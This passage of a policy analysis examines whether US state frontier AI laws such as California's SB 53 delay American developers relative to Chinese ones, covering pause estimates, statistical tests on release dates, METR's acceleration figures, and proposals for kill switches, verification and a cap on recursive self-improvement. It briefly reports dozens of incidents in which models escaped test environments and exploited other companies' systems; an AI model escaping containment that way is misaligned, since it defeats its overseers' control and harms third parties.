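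There are good reasons to distrust the modeled figure. Larsen and colleagues say it is unclear how far reinforcement learning can go without better pretraining, and if it can't go far, w is higher than the model assumes. One reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could slow it more than postponing the run. Another wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages anyway, in which case even two days might be an overestimate.

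The forecasters also want AI development to slow down a lot, so they have a reason to stress how little a voluntary pause achieves, although they published a similar analysis of measures they like better. Amodei called the delay substantial, which doesn't necessarily contradict their analysis. He was comparing six weeks with the few months that usually separate American companies, while they were estimating when particular capabilities would arrive.

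### A short wait that repeats

The 14-day waiting period is a third as long as the pretraining postponement, but the same forecasters expect it to matter more. Lifland projects that if Anthropic kept it up while AI was taking over AI research, the median delay would be about two weeks to the full automation of that research and four weeks to the automation of nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Because both analyses use the same takeoff model, their agreement adds little confidence.

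The wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Each model helps build the next, so giving researchers one model two weeks late also delays its successor. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

In these estimates, the lasting delay is about 6 percent of the pretraining pause but more than 250 percent of the 14-day wait. The length of a legal requirement is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on the lead. That effect depends more on whether the requirement interrupts research, and whether it does so once or for every model.

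A developer that delays a release by three days to finish SB 53's transparency report could lose three days of sales but almost no capability, because its researchers can already use the model. A state law that delayed internal use of each model by three days would probably reduce the American lead much more.

### What release dates can reveal

An obvious test is to compare the intervals between American frontier releases before and after 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, and it would include far too few releases to detect a small effect.

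The number of intervals needed in each period is about

n = 15.7 × (σ/d)²,

where d is the number of days the law adds to each interval, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the intervals vary for other reasons. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, and the 2 allows for uncertainty in both averages.

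If σ is 60 days and d is 7 days, then n = 15.7 × (60/7)², or roughly 1,150 intervals before the law and the same number after it. These inputs are illustrative, so the table also shows a lower σ and other delays.

| Days added to each interval | Intervals needed per period if σ = 30 | Intervals needed per period if σ = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| 7 | 288 | 1,150 |
| 14 | 72 | 288 |
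| 30 | 16 | 63 |
| 60 | 4 | 16 |

The test for a seven-day effect with σ at 60 would need about six times as many releases as the 375 in GovAI's study, and most of those were not frontier models. Suppose a researcher had 25 intervals on each side of January 2026, which would mean five for each of five companies. The smallest effect the test could reliably detect is then

60 × √(15.7/25) ≈ 48 days.

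Even if a law added a month to every interval between American releases, this test would have a good chance of missing the effect. The calculation also somewhat overstates the test's sensitivity because it treats every interval as independent. A competitor's launch or a chip shortage can shift several companies' releases at once.

Intervals also have a more basic problem that extra data can't solve. If the law makes every release seven days late but the next project always starts on time, all the release dates move back together, and the only interval that changes is the one spanning 1 January 2026. The test would find nothing even though the lead was seven days shorter. It can detect only delays that accumulate. If every interval grew by seven days, a company would lose nearly the whole 64-day lead in nine releases, so the harm could become serious long before the intervals provided good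 evidence of it.

One could instead compare the lead itself before and after the law. By Raschka's measure, it was on average about 50 days shorter for the two Kimi models released in the second half of 2026 than for DeepSeek-R1, which came out before the law. A shorter lead would be expected if the race objection were right. But one observation before the law and two after it can't establish a trend, let alone its cause. The lead could have shrunk just as much without the law because Moonshot built very good models.

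### Anthropic sped up while the law was in force

Supporters of SB 53 may be tempted to cite METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described this more broadly, as Anthropic developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. SB 53 was in force for most of the faster period, so it did not stop Anthropic's progress.

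But a law can slow a company down even while something else speeds it up. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI's own contribution to research accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic might have accelerated slightly more without SB 53. The estimate can't settle this, because nobody knows how fast the company would have progressed that year without the law.

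METR's figures are also too imprecise to show a small effect. Its main measure, a capability index, had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Suppose the law cost Anthropic seven days of progress over a year in which it would otherwise have progressed at exactly twice the old rate. The measured rate would be

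2 × 358/365 ≈ 1.96.

The difference of 0.04 is about a thirtieth of the width of METR's confidence interval.

The dates make the comparison even harder. METR's faster period begins in October 2025, three months before SB 53 took effect, and METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration late that year. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dates a drastic acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026 and attributes it mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Anyone who simply compared 2025 with 2026 would wrongly credit SB 53 with this speed-up.

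There is no good comparison group for a difference-in-differences analysis, which could otherwise remove trends that affect every developer. SB 53 covers nearly all the leading American companies, and Chinese developers face export controls, different regulations and their own shortage of chips. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so a delay to American models can also delay Chinese ones. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration was 1.4 times rather than 1.9. METR's two possible explanations for that gap both concern how well the index measures Anthropic's models, not state law.

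Any real delay matters more when progress is faster. If Anthropic now improves its models twice as quickly, a seven-day delay loses it as much capability as a 14-day delay did before. People concerned about the American lead can reasonably say that a delay too small to worry about in 2024 deserves more attention now.

### Data that would answer the question

Internal release logs would be much more useful than public dates because they could show directly how long the transparency report delayed each model's release. With public dates, a researcher has to separate that delay from everything else that makes the intervals between releases irregular.

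The number of releases needed falls dramatically. If researchers measure each wait and test whether the average is above zero, the formula becomes

n = 7.8 × (σ/d)².

The constant is half as large because there is only one average to estimate, but the smaller σ reduces the required sample more. σ might be five days for waits for a report, compared with sixty for release intervals. In that case, 22 releases would be enough to detect an average wait of three days, and four or five would be enough for seven days. A few companies could supply that many within a year or two.

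The logs could understate a delay, because employees know when a report is due and may schedule the rest of the launch around it. They could also overstate one if a company that opposes the law declares its models ready too early. A study would need records made before anyone knew how they would be used, such as engineering tickets and calendar entries, and a record of the hours that safety researchers spent on state documents. It would also need to establish which pre-release tests a company would have run without the law, which logs cannot fully show.

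Developers could make a slowdown easier to detect by publishing the dates when they finish training models. Kaplan released Anthropic's pretraining loss curve on 4 December 2026, after OpenAI's chief scientist published his company's, and noted that laboratories rarely share such data. A dated series of internal measurements could show whether development slowed, even if release dates did not change. The series would also need capability scores, because loss alone would miss progress from reinforcement learning.

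Outside evaluators working inside the companies could check the records. For its assessment of Anthropic, METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. An assessment of legal delays could probably be smaller, but confidentiality would still be an obstacle. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because releasing it could help other developers. The average number of days that models waited for a transparency report is much less sensitive than a training method, so a company should find it easier to release.

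These records would cover only American developers. To calculate the relative delay, researchers would also need to know when Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba finished their models and how long filing or other reviews delayed their release. Chinese developers have little reason to publish this information, and no American state can compel them to do so.

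## Whether stricter and more numerous state laws would change the answer

Today's state laws probably delay American developers by a few days at most, but the race objection could still be right about future laws. More states may legislate, their laws may start to conflict, and each new law may be stricter than the last. There is little sign of conflict so far, but California is considering much stricter duties, some of which could delay models by weeks.

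### Are the states drifting apart?

The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of laws. With n different laws, n(n − 1)/2 pairs could contradict each other, which is 3 pairs for three laws, 45 for ten and 1,225 for fifty. But if fifty states passed the same text, none of the pairs would conflict, so the number of possible conflicts depends on how many distinct versions there are.

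The frontier laws have mostly converged. New York rewrote its Act to follow California's, and Illinois copied much of New York's. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that state lawmakers have stepped back from broad attempts to regulate AI, although they introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025.

Where state laws differ, as on deadlines for incident reports, a developer can usually comply with all of them by following the strictest. The laws contradict each other only if one state forbids what another requires, which rarely happens with duties to publish documents.

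State laws could still become stricter as they converge. Ziosi and colleagues argue that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. If California passes a stricter law and other states copy it, developers will face uniform but more burdensome laws.

### Audits are the main difference

Illinois's law requires independent audits, and a pending Michigan bill would too, while a Massachusetts bill would leave them optional. California does not require them, but it has passed two laws about auditors.

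Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state approve "independent verification organizations", expert bodies that can assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out audits needed to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Neither law requires developers to have an audit (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). But under SB 813 an audit can count as evidence if someone later sues the developer over harm, so a developer worried about lawsuits might wait for an audit before releasing a model.

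Newsom's office called these laws the first of their kind, but WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists California as the third state to recognize AI auditors in this way, after Connecticut and Virginia. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because they could add to regulatory fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing.

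If five states each required a separate audit, and each audit took as much money and staff time as the earlier guess for Illinois, a developer would spend about $15.6 million and 12,500 hours of staff time a year. A leading developer could easily afford the money. But if 20 safety researchers shared the work, each would lose nearly 16 weeks a year, and the company needs those researchers to test new models. If all five states accepted the same audit, each researcher would lose about three weeks. Whether states accept one another's audits could therefore matter more than how many states require one.

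### California's plans for stricter rules

On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered officials to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws within two months. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) told them to consider four ideas:

- Large frontier developers would host independent auditors in their laboratories.
- Independent organizations would verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments.
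- Every frontier model would have a "kill switch", which an independent organization would keep testing.
- Developers would have to report a wider range of incidents in which they lose control of a model.

The kill switch revives part of SB 1047, as Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes.

Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November, and they go further than the four ideas. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies. It would require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

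R Street's *California's AI Contradiction* had already accused Newsom of abandoning the demand for evidence he made in his 2024 veto when he signed an order in the spring. That complaint is weaker against the November recommendations, which followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in other companies' systems. Those incidents are good evidence that the risk is real, but they don't show that these particular rules would reduce it at an acceptable cost.

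None of this is law yet. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reports that four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the recommendations. State Senator Jerry McNerney has announced his own proposal for safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and State Senator Josh Becker has proposed his own bill on "pacing" AI development.

### Which proposals would make a developer wait

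The published summaries leave some timing details unclear, so the table shows what each proposal would do if legislators drafted it in the most natural way.

| Proposal | What the developer would wait for | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline standards set by the state | Fixing a model that fails | None for most models, possibly long for some |
| Independent tests during training and development | Results, if the next stage depends on them | Could slow research on every model |
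| Verified transparency reports | The verifier's approval, if due before release | Days for each release |
| Verified shutdown system | Building and testing the system | Mostly before the first covered model |
| Auditors in the laboratory | Nothing | Staff time only |
| Wider incident reporting | Nothing | Staff time after an incident |
| Emergency shutdown order | Permission to restart | Rare, but possibly long |
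| Cap on recursive self-improvement | Nothing at release | Slower research for as long as the cap applies |

Verification is the easiest to estimate. As before, let w be the days a transparency report needs after the last test result, and k the days the rest of the launch needs. If a verifier then needs v more days, the delay becomes

max(0, w + v − k).

Suppose the report takes three days, the verifier then takes ten, and the rest of the launch work takes five days alongside them. Under today's laws, the report causes no delay. With verification, the release is eight days late, which is an eighth of the 64-day lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro. An auditor who already worked in the laboratory might need only two days, which would eliminate the delay. Embedded auditors could therefore make a strict law faster to comply with, even though they sound intrusive.

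Tests required before internal use would shrink the American lead much more than an eight-day delay to a release. Gould and Bostock's estimates imply that each day researchers wait to use a new model delays superintelligence by 2.1 to 2.6 days. At that rate, a ten-day check on every model would delay it by 21 to 26 days. The estimates are rough, but such a check could plausibly shrink the lead more than all three current laws together.

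Some companies may soon do similar tests without a law. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. If they create one and wait for its results, a state testing requirement would add only the tests the industry body left out.

### The cap on automated research

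The cap could affect the lead far more than any other proposal. In Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI describes it as a ban on recursive self-improvement. But AI Special Session, which campaigns for an immediate cap, quotes this line from the report on its page *Newsom*: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The state would hold the power in reserve until automated research created a material risk of catastrophe.

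METR's estimates for Anthropic give a sense of what the strictest possible cap might do. If a cap removed AI's whole contribution to the company's recent speed-up, perhaps 80 percent of it, Anthropic's speed would fall from 2 to 1.2 times the old rate, or by 40 percent. If Chinese developers kept going at the same speed, the 64-day lead would last

64 / 0.4 = 160 days.

This is close to a worst case. A cap on models that design their successors without human input would probably still let researchers use AI to write code. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so they would slow down somewhat too. But even a cap with a tenth of this effect would delay Anthropic by about 15 days a year, and the delay would keep growing for as long as the cap applied. Supporters may still consider the delay worthwhile because they think this kind of research could end in catastrophe and want to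 slow it.

A developer might escape a California cap by moving the restricted research to a data center and staff in another state, because California courts presume that state laws don't apply to conduct outside California. The move would be disruptive, but it would limit both the damage to the American lead and the cap's value as a safety measure. A federal cap would be much harder to avoid within the United States, so it could do more for safety but also more harm to the lead.

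### Would a federal standard be lighter?

The main federal drafts would make the rules more uniform, but most would also make them stricter.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. The draft would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years but let them regulate use and deployment. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, according to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could still enforce the federal version.

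The federal draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish frameworks covering almost the same catastrophic risks as California's SB 53. It also provides for regular audits, which California does not require. Fines could reach $1 million a day, so a 30-day violation could cost a developer $30 million, compared with $1 million in California if a court treated it as a single violation.

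The federal draft would remove some duplication for a developer that already complies with all three state laws, but it would probably change little else. It would be a heavier burden for a developer worried mainly about SB 53. It also might not settle the rules for long, because the ban on state laws would expire after three years.

Groups that want strong rules also opposed the draft. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, said it would turn the current minimum into a "federal ceiling". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups.

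Another federal bill was circulating in Congress by October. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks complained that Anthropic had written it and that it treated models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

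Sacks is right that this threshold would cover many more companies. At DeepSeek-V3's prices, a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $17 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. "Most of Silicon Valley" is still an exaggeration, because most start-ups build on other companies' models. A revenue test like the one in the state laws would also exempt small companies from the heaviest duties.

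People worried about China might like one feature of the lower threshold, since it would probably cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, at least on paper.

Other federal proposals are stricter still. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to create binding safety standards and mandatory audits, while letting states go further. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have federal agencies sort models into hazard levels, as they do with nuclear facilities, and put independent examiners inside companies. If a developer had to wait for an examiner to classify each model, the delay could easily exceed any caused by SB 53.

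The lightest federal option would be to override state laws and let the industry regulate itself. WilmerHale reports that at the end of September the heads of leading AI companies met President Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favored self-regulation. This option would remove the burden of state laws, but uniformity alone doesn't justify it, since a strict federal law would also be uniform.

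### The Justice Department's case in Colorado

The December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Its best-known action was against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, not a frontier AI law. xAI sued to block the Colorado law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026).

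Colorado then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request to block it (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). By July the state had repealed the rules, but the Trump administration was still singling them out in a new proposal (Sequeira (2026), *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). ABC News reported in June that the White House had given no sign of going to court against a state AI law, but ABC evidently overlooked the Colorado case.

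The lawsuit over Colorado's AI law is probably not a bellwether for the frontier laws, although AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Joins xAI Colorado AI Law Challenge 2026* (2026) calls it one for state AI regulation. The government argued that Colorado forced companies to alter what their models produce in order to avoid discrimination. A duty to publish a safety framework raises different questions, such as whether a state can compel a company to disclose information. The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. A court could still strike one of them down, but so far the task force has done little to relieve frontier developers of the burden its supporters say these laws impose.

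### Have developers moved or held models back?

There seems to be no documented case of a frontier developer leaving California, moving abroad or withholding a model because of a state frontier law. Jon Iwry of Wharton's Accountable AI Lab named relocation as a possible risk of SB 53 but gave no example. The Los Angeles Times story *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025) is not an example either, because the bill Newsom rejected concerned companion chatbots for young people.

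California's own figures aren't much use either. Newsom boasts in his September order that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in the state. Iwry gives the same figure from a 2025 report, so the order's figure may be old, and it can't show whether any companies have left since SB 53 took effect.

Developers have little reason to move under the current laws. A company that sells frontier models to Californians has to comply with SB 53 wherever its offices are, so moving to Texas wouldn't free it from the transparency report. That could change if California adopted stricter rules, such as requiring tests during training or limiting automated research, because whether a company had to comply might then depend on where it did the work. A first sign that the laws were affecting development would be a company moving its training or research staff to another state, well before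 any company moved to another country.

### After the November elections

Newsom leaves office in January 2027. In late November he said he was "ready to go" on new AI laws but needed legislative leaders to join him, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). He plans to issue another executive order in the second week of December so that state agencies can start preparing for laws the legislature has not yet passed.

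His successor, Xavier Becerra, is likely to continue the work. Becerra called the November report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly on safety standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. His promises do not include the cap on recursive self-improvement, the recommendation that could shorten the American lead most. California laws usually take effect the January after they pass, so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would apply from January 2028. Moses notes that a bill could take effect sooner with a two-thirds vote.

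Democrats also won both houses of Congress in November. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong federal AI legislation has become much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it. The Democratic majorities probably make it harder to pass a bill that overrides state laws without replacing them. If Congress and Trump can't agree on a replacement, stricter California rules could take effect before any federal standard exists.
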